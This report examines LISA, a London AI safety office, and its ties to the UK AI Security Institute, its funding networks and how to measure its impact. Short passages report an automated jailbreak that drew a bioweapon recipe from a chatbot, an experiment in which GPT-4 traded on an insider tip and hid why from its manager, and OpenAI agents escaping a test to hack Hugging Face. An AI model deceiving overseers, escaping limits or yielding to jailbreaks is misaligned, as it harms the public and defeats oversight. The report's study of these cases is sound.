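In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That year his government set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November, two months after LISA opened, Sunak announced the taskforce's permanent replacement, the AI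 Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons for the state to test models itself. AI companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and only governments could run tests that required very sensitive national security knowledge.

The institute took its present name in February 2025. Adam Beaumont, its director later that year, described the change in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) as a shift to a clearer and more focused remit. That remit went beyond the criminals and hostile states that the new name suggests. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about the renamed institute and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

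### AISI in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's article put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, which is probably too low because AISI also employs policy and operations staff. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, £20,000 more than the most LISA offered its first chief executive.

The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, probably spread over several years. That is enough to cover LISA's original Core budget for 200 years. The equivalent American body will receive about $10 million this year. In November 2026 the British government announced another £500 million, but not all of it is for AISI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils alongside testing AI models, and doesn't give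 AISI's share.

Hogarth chairs the institute, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are its directors. Beaumont was still interim director in May. At the end of September, Jade Leung, who helped build AISI's research teams, gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

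Leung also advises a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office. It shares only a similar name and some of the same people with the 2023 taskforce. Ollie Ilott heads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott was AISI's first director, so AISI probably has someone close to the prime minister who is sympathetic to its work.

AISI has no power to regulate companies or make them hand over a model, so its researchers work with whatever access a company gives them. They don't learn how the companies trained the models they test.

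In May a reporter watched four AISI researchers ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave them a recipe. The researchers share such findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and The Star's article says it found major gaps in every leading model it tested.

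### Links between AISI and LISA

Most of the links between LISA and the institute are through LISA's residents and visiting programmes. The closest thing to a direct tie is in LISA's announcement, where Fox and colleagues said they planned to strengthen their partnership with the institute. They gave no details of a contract, a joint programme or an agreement about desks.

#### Apollo's partnership

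Fox and colleagues described Apollo Research as a partner of AISI. The relationship is older than the institute, since Apollo was already working with the taskforce at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Taskforce members presented an Apollo experiment there in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, acted on an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

This partnership is Apollo's, not LISA's. LISA gave Apollo somewhere to work, and other residents may have learned from Apollo's staff which kinds of evidence officials find useful. If Apollo doesn't follow LISA to King's Cross, the partnership will no longer be based at LISA.

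#### People who moved to AISI

Some of LISA's early residents left to do safety research at AISI, according to Fox and colleagues, who gave neither names nor numbers. Pivotal also lists AISI among its alumni's employers.

Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact, who sat on LISA's first advisory board, appears to have moved to the AI Security Institute. A Jamie Bernardi is among the contributors to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). This is probably the same person, though the list gives only names.

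AISI has more than 100 technical staff in London and provides some of the jobs that LISA's office can't. But AISI can recruit without LISA's help. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the people who attack models to find weaknesses), came from Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. A five-person organisation at LISA may also struggle to match AISI's salaries.

#### Supervisors and speakers

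Recent supervisors at LASR Labs have included AISI researchers. This may be the most useful working link, because a team at LISA can spend 12 weeks on a question that someone inside government wants answered. But the link is with LASR rather than LISA, so it would continue if LASR moved to another building.

The evidence about speakers is weaker. Fox and colleagues named four past speakers, who came from Berkeley, Google DeepMind and FAR AI. The civil servant who worked with BlueDot at the office may not have been from AISI.

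#### Grants

LISA's known grants came from Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed, not AISI. AISI does fund outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. A researcher at LISA could have applied for a grant of between £50,000 and £1 million. If they won one and used some of it for desk fees, a little of AISI's money would reach LISA.

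#### Evaluation software

AISI publishes Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a method for having the model attempt them and a way to score the results. AISI also released ControlArena, for experiments on keeping a model under control even if it tries to misbehave.

ARENA teaches Inspect in its evaluation week, and Apollo has adopted it for its own tests, so people who learn it at LISA can use it from their first day at Apollo or AISI. Researchers elsewhere, such as in Berkeley, can also download and learn Inspect, but those in London can meet over lunch with people who use it every day.

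### Do AISI and LISA overlap?

Fox and colleagues expected some readers to think that AISI made LISA redundant. They called this a misconception, because AISI concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models while LISA would house fundamental research.

That distinction was too simple even in early 2024. Apollo, one of LISA's main residents, worked on evaluation. Fox and colleagues used Apollo's partnership with AISI to argue that LISA and AISI complemented each other, but the partnership also shows that people at LISA were doing the same kind of work as AISI. The government's founding paper had also described supporting research as part of the state's role.

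The overlap has grown since then. AISI now studies whether models can detect when they are being tested, a concern that *Taken out of context* had already raised at LISA. AISI has also worked on detecting models that hide their abilities, which is similar to Apollo's work on finding models that hide their aims.

The Alignment Project makes the original claim even harder to defend. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Recipients could also get computing power and regular advice from AISI's alignment researchers. LISA's planned fellowships would have offered similar support on a much smaller scale.

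LISA still serves people whom AISI doesn't, such as newcomers and independent researchers who need a desk. Its residents can also publish results that embarrass a minister, while AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Fox and colleagues would have had a stronger case if they had distinguished LISA from AISI by whom it serves and how openly its residents can work, rather than by what they study.

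Some overlap is useful. If Apollo and AISI test the same model and disagree, each has a reason to look for its own mistakes. The benefit is smaller if both use the same software and hire from the same courses, because they could then make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

AISI may also provide less funding in future. It said it expected to offer other academic grants but was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so a hub shouldn't budget for a second round. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. If ministers agree, LISA's old distinction will become a little more accurate again.

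### One small circle

In September 2023 Politico reported on how effective altruists were influencing Sunak's AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many people in it consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Critics worried that this view was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination by biased software.

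LISA shows how close the connections are. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, paid for much of LISA's office, several of the programmes in it and some of Apollo's early work. Apollo became a partner of the taskforce, and other LISA residents took jobs at the institute that followed. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic, as had Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy.

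This can cause trouble even when everyone is honest. Suppose an official asks a charity, an evaluator and a government researcher which risk matters most, and all three give the same answer. The official may count these as three independent opinions, even though they may amount to only one if the three trained together, had the same funder and discussed the question over lunch.

OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project, and AISI tests both companies' models. ARIA, a government research agency, also funds the project. Its chair, Matt Clifford, used to advise the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep the ARIA job. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether the government considered any conflict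 too serious to manage by having someone leave the room.

#### Replies to the concern

Few people outside the big companies knew how to test advanced models in 2023. If the government had refused to work with anyone connected to this circle, it would have relied even more on what the companies said about their own models. This was a good defence of the taskforce, but it is weaker for AISI now, because an institute with over 100 technical staff has had time to recruit more widely.

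AISI has done some of that. Its employees also come from universities and the intelligence agencies, and Beaumont previously worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Most of its funding is public, so it could survive a change in Open Philanthropy's priorities much more easily than LISA could.

Hogarth dealt with his financial conflict by selling his Anthropic stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale cost him a great deal. Conflicts that come from friendships and shared assumptions are harder to remove than financial ones.

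AISI's results are also some evidence of its independence, since it found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's Claude as well as in rival models. But AISI keeps much of its work private, so outsiders can't check whether it treats every company equally.

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident gave ministers practical reasons to care about losing control of AI, and it weakened the complaint that effective altruists worried about the wrong problems. Even if the critics were wrong about the danger, they could still be right that government needs advice from people outside one network.

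LISA could publish its residents' main funders and ask evaluators to say whether they have contracts with AISI or with the companies they test. An official looking for a second opinion could then check whether it came from an independent source.

### When AISI lost access to new models

In April 2026 voluntary access was working very well for AISI. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

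By September the White House wanted American officials to test new models before the UK AI Security Institute did (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the aim was to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The models launched that month included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). The White House reversed its position in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

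| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tests Mythos | The Star |
| September | Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations, leaving out AISI | Stan |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI launch Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna | Kelly |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | Stan |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request | The Straits Times |

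Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI when Politico published its story.

Even a short interruption can be serious, because a missed chance to test a model before release can't be recovered. AISI could examine the public versions of the September models, as anyone could, but by then millions of people could be using them.

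Anthropic and OpenAI had hundreds of employees in London, and both had agreed to work with AISI, but the US government could still interrupt that work with a request. A founder who picks a city for its access to government should therefore find out which decisions that government can make.

Britain could pass a law requiring companies to share their models with AISI, and Onwurah asked ministers whether they were considering new legal requirements. Such a law would strengthen AISI's position with companies that wanted to stay out of the dispute. It would be less useful if Washington forbade them to share a model. Britain could then keep the model off its own market, but it would struggle to force an American company to break American rules.

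### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham, the prime minister, about AI companies using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They saw evidence that this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but thought AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They also believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

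Burnham read two passages to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript. Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People should be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
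- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

His office also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham would chair. AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and would make its expertise available to companies and other countries.

The letter probably strengthened a decision that was already well advanced. Burnham had a full set of principles ready a day after it arrived, and he told MPs that he had also drawn on conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Still, AISI's directors could put a technical warning in front of the prime minister and have him read it aloud in Parliament, which no LISA resident could count on doing alone.

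The best argument for being near AISI is probably that research can reach ministers through it. A researcher at LISA who finds a new way to detect dangerous behaviour can show it to a supervisor or former colleague at AISI, which can tell ministers if it confirms the result. AISI lists informing policymakers as one of its three main routes to impact, along with developing international standards and acting as an independent technical partner to AI companies.

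Burnham's principles are not yet legal duties. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so AISI still depends on their consent.

### What a nearby hub gains and risks

If governments start requiring independent checks, evaluators like Apollo should get more work. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British evaluators become trusted suppliers, and the national accreditation service to certify those that meet its requirements. They say the country's AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems are safe and reliable, provides 12,500 jobs. Most of those jobs must have little to do with LISA's concerns, since even Apollo employs only a few dozen people.

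Even a few more evaluators paying full price would make LISA less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it would have to avoid replacing one dominant funder with another. If evaluators funded mainly by government contracts rented 40 dedicated places at LISA's 2025 price, they would pay about £259,000 a year after VAT. LISA could lose that income if a minister cancelled the contracts, even for reasons unrelated to LISA.

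Certification could also make residents more cautious. An evaluator that needs AISI's approval to win contracts has a reason not to criticise AISI's tests, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet. LISA can protect some independence by keeping a mix of residents, including academics and charities that don't want government work. It should also keep AISI staff out of decisions about which evaluators get desks.

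Changes in government are harder to guard against. AISI has worked under three prime ministers in three years, and its leadership changed again in 2026. A contact may leave within months, so organisations that rely on one official would be safer knowing several, preferably in different departments.

LISA would still have a reason to exist if AISI closed, because Google DeepMind, the training programmes and LISA's own residents are also nearby. A smaller hub built mainly to advise one government agency would be in a much worse position. Its founder should know which other organisations would want the work if the agency stopped asking for it.

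## Measuring whether the office made a difference

A funder assessing LISA should ask whether good work happened there, whether the office caused any of it, and whether the result was worth the money. Good work could happen at LISA without the office having caused it, because talented researchers might have done the same work in another building.

### Did good work happen at LISA?

In its first funding proposal, LISA listed five recent papers with authors who worked mainly from its office. All five went online within about five weeks of one another.

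| Paper | First version online | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Taken out of context* | 1 September 2023 | Models can pass a test after training only on a description of it |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 15 September 2023 | A second network can split a model's activity into more readable features |
| *The Reversal Curse* | 21 September 2023 | Models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other |
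| *How to Catch an AI Liar* | 26 September 2023 | A model's answers to unrelated questions can reveal that it has just lied |
| *Copy Suppression* | 6 October 2023 | One component of a small model discourages it from repeating earlier words |

LISA opened that September, and research like this usually takes months, so the researchers must have done most of the work earlier, some of them probably in MATS's old Moorgate office. A late-September deadline for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, may explain the timing.

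*Copy Suppression* has the clearest link to the office. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, wrote in a testimonial for LISA that two of its authors, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, had used LISA as their office during MATS. He may have been counting Moorgate as part of LISA, as BlueDot Impact later did.

The team studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Attention heads move information between words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model make "love" a likely next word. This head makes it less likely, which helps the model predict "war". The team explained 76.9% of the head's effect, which was unusually complete at the time.

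Their finding also helped explain why a model partly recovers when researchers switch off one of its components. If that component was pushing the model towards "love", the head has nothing left to suppress. In 2024 Nanda and Cody Rushing, who had also worked on the earlier paper, found that this recovery happens in many models and has several causes, so copy suppression explains only part of it.

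For *The Reversal Curse*, researchers trained models on invented facts, such as who had composed a fictional piece of music. A model that learned the fact with the composer's name first usually couldn't name the composer when given the piece. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. In 2024 researchers at Meta reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, which suggests the problem came largely from the training method.

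The sparse autoencoder paper probably had the most influence. Anthropic applied the same method to one of its main Claude models in 2024 and found millions of features. But in 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic had developed the method independently and published its own version in October 2023, so the field would have had the idea within weeks even without the paper.

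The list is good evidence that LISA started with strong researchers around it. To show what they did after it opened, LISA would need a list of papers that residents began there.

#### The two-year goals

Fox and colleagues set five goals for LISA's next two years. The period ended around early 2026.

| Goal | Evidence by 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| House significant research | Apollo's tests for scheming; LASR papers at NeurIPS | How much the office contributed |
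| Help member organisations mature | Apollo had about 35 people in London; BlueDot raised $25 million | Whether they would have grown as fast elsewhere |
| Help alumni into important jobs | Early residents joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI | Names, numbers and what they would have done otherwise |
| Support varied research agendas and find new ones | Residents and visitors work on interpretability, evaluation, governance and biodefence | A clear example of an agenda that began at LISA |
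| Bring new people and organisations into the field | Several training cohorts a year | How many stay in the field because of LISA |

The evidence is weakest for the fourth goal. LISA had already credited its residents with helping to develop six agendas through the MATS extension, including sparse autoencoders and natural abstractions (the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts). But the American researcher John Wentworth had been writing about natural abstractions since at least 2021, so residents may have improved an agenda that already existed.

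None of the goals included a number, so LISA could reasonably describe all five as met or partly met. The alumni goal came closest to a real test, because Fox and colleagues expected some alumni would otherwise have had careers outside AI safety. LISA could check this by asking people about their plans before they arrive.

### Did the office cause any of it?

#### What residents and visitors said

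LISA used its testimonials to help raise money, and they include none from people who left because the office didn't help them.

Some of the benefits also came before LISA. In a testimonial for LISA, Callum McDougall wrote that participants in ARENA's second course had gone on to work at Apollo, Leap Labs and Conjecture. He thought sharing an office with MATS scholars had helped them form useful connections. That course took place in Moorgate, so it is evidence that shared offices help in general, but not that the one LISA opened later did.

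The most useful testimonials name the people involved. Joseph Miller, a research engineer at FAR AI, wrote that he had questioned Conmy in person about a paper he was following up. He had also discussed autoencoders with Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the sparse autoencoder paper. Miller could have emailed both of them, but it is easier to ask a vague question and refine it in conversation.

The value of a hire is harder to estimate. If Leap Labs would otherwise have hired someone almost as good as the researcher its founder met at the office, the office's contribution was the small difference between the two candidates plus some saved recruiting time. If Leap would have found nobody for six months, the contribution was much larger. LISA could find out by asking the employer soon after each hire.

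#### Laboratories that had to move

People usually choose to work near those they already want to work with, so simply comparing people who share a building with people who don't exaggerates the effect of sharing one. Researchers could get around this problem by studying the Jussieu university campus in Paris, which moved its laboratories in five waves from 1997 while contractors removed asbestos from the buildings. Laboratories often had little notice and little say in where they went.

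Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used about 39,500 publications to compare pairs of laboratories before and after these moves. The moves put 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248 others. Sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to collaborate. But only 0.4% of all pairs published together in a typical year, and the effect came to about 1.5 extra collaborating pairs a year for every 100 pairs that the moves brought together.

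The increase took at least two years to appear. It was clearest among laboratories that had worked on different topics, while those with similar interests showed no clear change. When laboratories in the same building collaborated, they were also 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most cited quarter.

Separating two laboratories had no clear effect on whether they worked together. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, takes this as evidence that physical proximity matters more for starting a working relationship than for keeping one.

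Across the campus as a whole, though, the share of collaboration between laboratories fell, because laboratories lost more joint work with distant laboratories than they gained with their new neighbours. Catalini thought they might have worked more internally because their new neighbours were worse matches than the ones they would have chosen. A count of new partnerships inside LISA could similarly miss a loss of joint work with people elsewhere.

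#### Start-ups in one building

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied an American co-working building, which is much more like LISA. The building housed 251 start-ups over two and a half years and gave vacant offices to companies on a waiting list. The researchers checked whether each company adopted web software that another company on its floor already used.

Being within 20 metres raised the probability of this by 2.5 percentage points. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor had no more influence on each other than companies on different floors. A kitchen or other common area on the path between two offices extended the effect to about 30 metres.

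Neighbours learned most from each other when their companies were different. The building held a Friday lunch for about 250 people, and the researchers used check-in order to see who arrived together. Neighbouring companies were more likely to attend the same lunches, but different kinds of companies were less likely to do so than similar ones. When different kinds of companies did socialise, they were especially likely to adopt each other's software.

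Companies with a moderately varied set of neighbours were also the most likely to raise money, but only if they went to the lunches. This last result is weaker evidence, because energetic founders may attend more lunches and also raise more money.

#### Scientists who met for 90 minutes

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School that assigned researchers interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Being in the same session made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

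In absolute terms, the probability of a joint application rose from 0.16% to 0.28%, or 12 more applications for every 10,000 pairs, according to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment. Innovation Growth Lab also reports that working in the same hospital or clinical area had only about three times the effect of this single meeting.

The effect was larger for researchers in the same specialism, which seems to conflict with the findings from Paris and the start-ups. A later experiment suggests that the best matches share some but not all of their interests. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) varied which of 15,817 possible pairs of scientists had the chance to meet at a medical research symposium, and tracked their interactions with electronic badges. In a summary for managers, Guinan, Ganguli and their colleagues reported that scientists learned more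 from each other when they had some common interests, but that those in the same field might see each other as competitors.

#### What applies to LISA

Based on these studies, a shared office probably creates some collaborations that wouldn't otherwise happen. If LISA housed 30 research groups, there would be 435 possible pairs. At the Paris rate, about six more pairs would publish together in a typical year than if the groups were in separate buildings.

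Events might lead to a few more collaborations. LISA's *Dine & Align* was a dinner for 30 fellows from Cambridge programmes and others in the field, and 61 people attended. If all the fellows came, there were 930 possible pairs of a fellow and one of the 31 other guests. At the Harvard rate, the evening would lead to about one extra joint grant application. That is probably too optimistic, because nobody at a dinner talks to everyone, but one good project could easily justify the cost of the dinner.

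The distances matter for LISA's move to King's Cross, where its new office will be about four fifths the size of the American co-working building, with one more floor. Two groups at opposite ends may have as little contact as if they were in different buildings. LISA could, for example, put interpretability researchers near evaluators, with kitchens between them, since the two groups share some knowledge but don't compete for the same jobs.

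The benefit of short visits is less clear. The effect in the Paris laboratories took at least two years to appear, and most programmes at LISA last three months or less. But Catalini measured publications, which appear long after people start working together, and AI researchers often publish faster than biologists or physicists. If relationships survive separation as well as they did in Paris, a visitor could meet someone at LISA and write a paper with them from another city.

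LISA's effect could be larger than these studies suggest, because their subjects already had colleagues and a place to work, whereas an independent researcher in London might otherwise have neither. The effect could also be smaller, because many of LISA's early members already knew one another through MATS. None of the studies measured whether the extra work made AI safer. A hub could double the number of joint papers and still do little good if its members were working on the wrong problems.

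### The closure of the Lightcone Offices

That possibility led another hub to close. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI safety and related causes, and closed it in March 2023, six months before LISA opened.

Lightcone's office was a success by the usual measures. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* estimates that 500 to 600 people used it, including guests. More than 100 had roughly permanent access, and three organisations, including FAR AI, had their main office there. Rent, food, contractors and staff time cost about $1.4 million a year, or at most $14,000 for each person with permanent access.

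#### Why the organisers closed it

Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, had assumed that the people working on AI safety and effective altruism were broadly on the right track, so helping them do more would be good. He began to doubt this before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, one of the movement's largest donors, turned out to have committed fraud.

Habryka also thought that people worried about AI had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably sped up the race they feared. Some of what researchers called safety work looked to him much like work to make AI more capable. If he was right, a more productive office could make the world more dangerous. He was unsure, but he no longer thought he could justify spending so much money and effort on helping everyone around him.

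His colleague Ben Pace had more practical reasons. He saw few new projects come from collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. This is the most direct evidence against LISA's theory of change, since Lightcone had a similar membership and gave people plenty of chances to meet. Pace also disliked committing to SERI MATS scholars for two and a half months before knowing them well. He would have preferred to meet more people at a four-day workshop and then invest in the best of them.

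The office also affected how people treated one another. Habryka worried that he had created an inner circle and had given in to social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people. Several researchers had told him they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley.

#### How others responded

Members disagreed about the office's value. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, someone who had worked there during SERI MATS estimated that they had learned more than three times as fast because they could talk to other researchers. Another commenter had become more optimistic about AI safety and, largely for that reason, thought Habryka and Pace had done far more good than they realised.

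One reader pointed out that Lightcone could have admitted fewer people. Habryka replied that he had set out to support the effective altruism community and didn't think he should decide alone who belonged to it. LISA has more freedom to choose whom it admits because its published purpose is to support AI safety research, which it can select for.

Another reader said that the organisations in the office had raised money from the same funders for a new one within a few weeks. If so, the closure probably caused them little more than some disruption, and Lightcone's own office may have made less difference than its attendance figures suggested, since its users could quickly replace it.

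Lightcone went on to run another shared space, Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mostly hosts programmes and events. When a reader asked why, Habryka said that Lighthaven charges for most things, which made relationships with users healthier. He added that it has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, all of whom he feels good about supporting.

LISA already does some of what Lightcone learned to do, such as charging for desks and hosting programmes. But it still plans to support a large permanent community, and it counts a resident's move to Anthropic or Google DeepMind as a success. Someone who shares Habryka's doubts about those companies might consider such a move harmful, so a funder has to decide whether these moves are good or bad before adding up job placements.

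Closing was also much easier for Lightcone than it would be for LISA. Lightcone rented from WeWork, which cost about 1.5 times as much as necessary, or around $280,000 extra a year, but allowed it to leave within about two months of announcing the closure. LISA has chosen a longer commitment in King's Cross, so it has more reason to test its assumptions before moving.

Habryka and Pace based their decision on experience and conversations, including interviews with 16 users, and had no comparison group. Their judgement deserves weight because they gave up a popular project they had built. But they couldn't know how much their members would have achieved without the office, and neither can LISA unless it starts collecting different information.

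### A measurement plan

#### Records to keep

LISA has promised regular reviews of its residents' impact. It could do these with a few simple records.

| Record | When to collect it | What a funder can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant will do if refused | On the application form | Whether a desk might change their plans |
| The panel's score and reason for its decision | Before telling the applicant | Who was close to getting in or being refused |
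| Attendance and desk location | Throughout membership | Who uses the office and who works near whom |
| New projects and hires, and how the people met | Every six months | Which relationships began at LISA |
| Current job, time spent on safety research and main results | One and two years after the decision | How accepted and refused applicants compare |

The last record is the most important, and LISA should collect it from every applicant. It could pay them a small amount to reply, because a survey that only enthusiastic members answer would be almost useless.

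A few independent reviewers should also read a sample of the results without knowing who had a desk. They should judge whether each project was useful for safety and whether it could have done harm. At least one reviewer should come from outside LISA's usual network.

#### Finding a comparison group

Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line would measure the office's effect better than comparing all members with all rejected applicants, since LISA tries to admit the strongest people. If LISA scores applicants out of 100 and admits those with at least 70, someone who scored 71 is probably very similar to someone who scored 69. A large difference between the two groups' later work would then be good evidence that the office helped.

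The main difficulty is the small sample. Suppose that, among applicants near the admission cutoff, 50% of those refused and 70% of those admitted do full-time safety research the following year. LISA would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 in each group, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, larger than the 20-point difference. LISA could enlarge the sample by combining several years of applications or asking Constellation and FAR Labs to collect the same information.

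It would be even better for LISA to draw lots when several applicants with nearly equal scores want one desk, which is arguably fairer than pretending to know who is best. Refused applicants might still come to events or work at Arcadia's office, so the comparison would measure the value of a desk at LISA, not of having any hub in London. It would also provide little evidence about large organisations such as Apollo, which are probably far above the admission cutoff.

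LISA could use the move to King's Cross to run another easy experiment. It could decide which organisations need to be together or apart, then assign the remaining locations by lot. After two years it could check whether groups within 20 metres of one another had started more projects together than groups on different floors.

#### The cost of an additional research-year

A research-year is one year of full-time AI safety research by one person, and it is additional if it wouldn't have happened without the office. The calculation below uses LISA's original Core budget of $2.28 million for 120 places, and assumes that 70% of the people who fill them would have done safety research anyway. The other assumptions are invented, and a funder should replace them with LISA's data.

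| | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share doing safety research | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Research-years gained from those people | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Extra work done by the other 84 | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Research-years gained from extra work | 0 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Salaries for the additional people, at $100,000 each | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
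| Total cost, including the office | $2.88 million | $3.48 million | $4.68 million |
| **Cost per additional research-year** | **$480,000** | **$215,000** | **$144,000** |

The calculation includes salaries because someone has to pay the people the office keeps in the field. It uses the full cost of the office, even if residents pay part of it, because much of their money comes from the same funders. A more careful version would subtract what residents would have spent on desks elsewhere. If the 84 people who would have done the research anyway had each paid $6,000 a year for another desk, the middle figure would fall to about $184,000.

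A funder could compare the office's cost with that of paying researchers directly. LISA expected a fellowship to cost about $100,000 a year. If half the fellows would have found other support for the same research, each additional research-year would cost about $200,000, close to the middle estimate for the office. The office would then be worth funding only if it did better than the middle estimate, or if it helped people fellowships couldn't reach.

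If a place at King's Cross cost twice as much as one at the current office and the benefits per person stayed the same, the middle estimate would rise to about $356,000. LISA could justify the higher cost if a larger community made each member more productive, but it would need a baseline from the current office to show this. A funder could ask LISA to start keeping records now, because an applicant's 2026 plans can't be reconstructed in 2028.

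## How a second centre changed the field's geography

The San Francisco Bay Area had more AI safety researchers than anywhere else before LISA opened, and it still does. London was a distant second. By 2025, London had a little under half as many technical safety staff as the Bay Area, though LISA was only one of several reasons for its growth.

### Where people work

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety researchers by city for 2026. The most useful source is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post that covers 115 organisations and research groups. It estimates from their websites how many people at each worked full-time on safety, and puts the whole field at about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025.

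The post doesn't give locations, so the table below is a rough tally that assigns each organisation's whole staff to its main office. It leaves out closed organisations and a duplicate entry.

| Staff in 2025 | Bay Area | London | Oxford | Cambridge | Elsewhere, remote or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 270 (44%) | 120 (20%) | 2 (under 1%) | 19 (3%) | 203 (33%) |
| Governance and other non-technical | 65 (13%) | 70 (14%) | 48 (10%) | 28 (6%) | 278 (57%) |
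| Total | 335 (30%) | 190 (17%) | 50 (5%) | 47 (4%) | 481 (44%) |

The Oxford figure includes 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford but now also has staff in London. Counting all of them under London instead would give London 110 non-technical staff, far more than the Bay Area.

The post's estimates of technical safety staff at the big AI companies all look low, at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, so the Bay Area's real lead is probably larger. The list also misses many academics and most independent researchers. London's total has certainly grown since, because AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, compared with the 50 in the list, but the Bay Area has grown too.

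The Bay Area's lead over London is larger in job adverts. In *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, an undated forum thread, a commenter looked up 112 AI safety and policy jobs on the board run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. San Francisco had 61 (54%), London had 16 (14%), and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. Because adverts reflect current hiring, a fast-growing company counts for more than a stable one of the same size.

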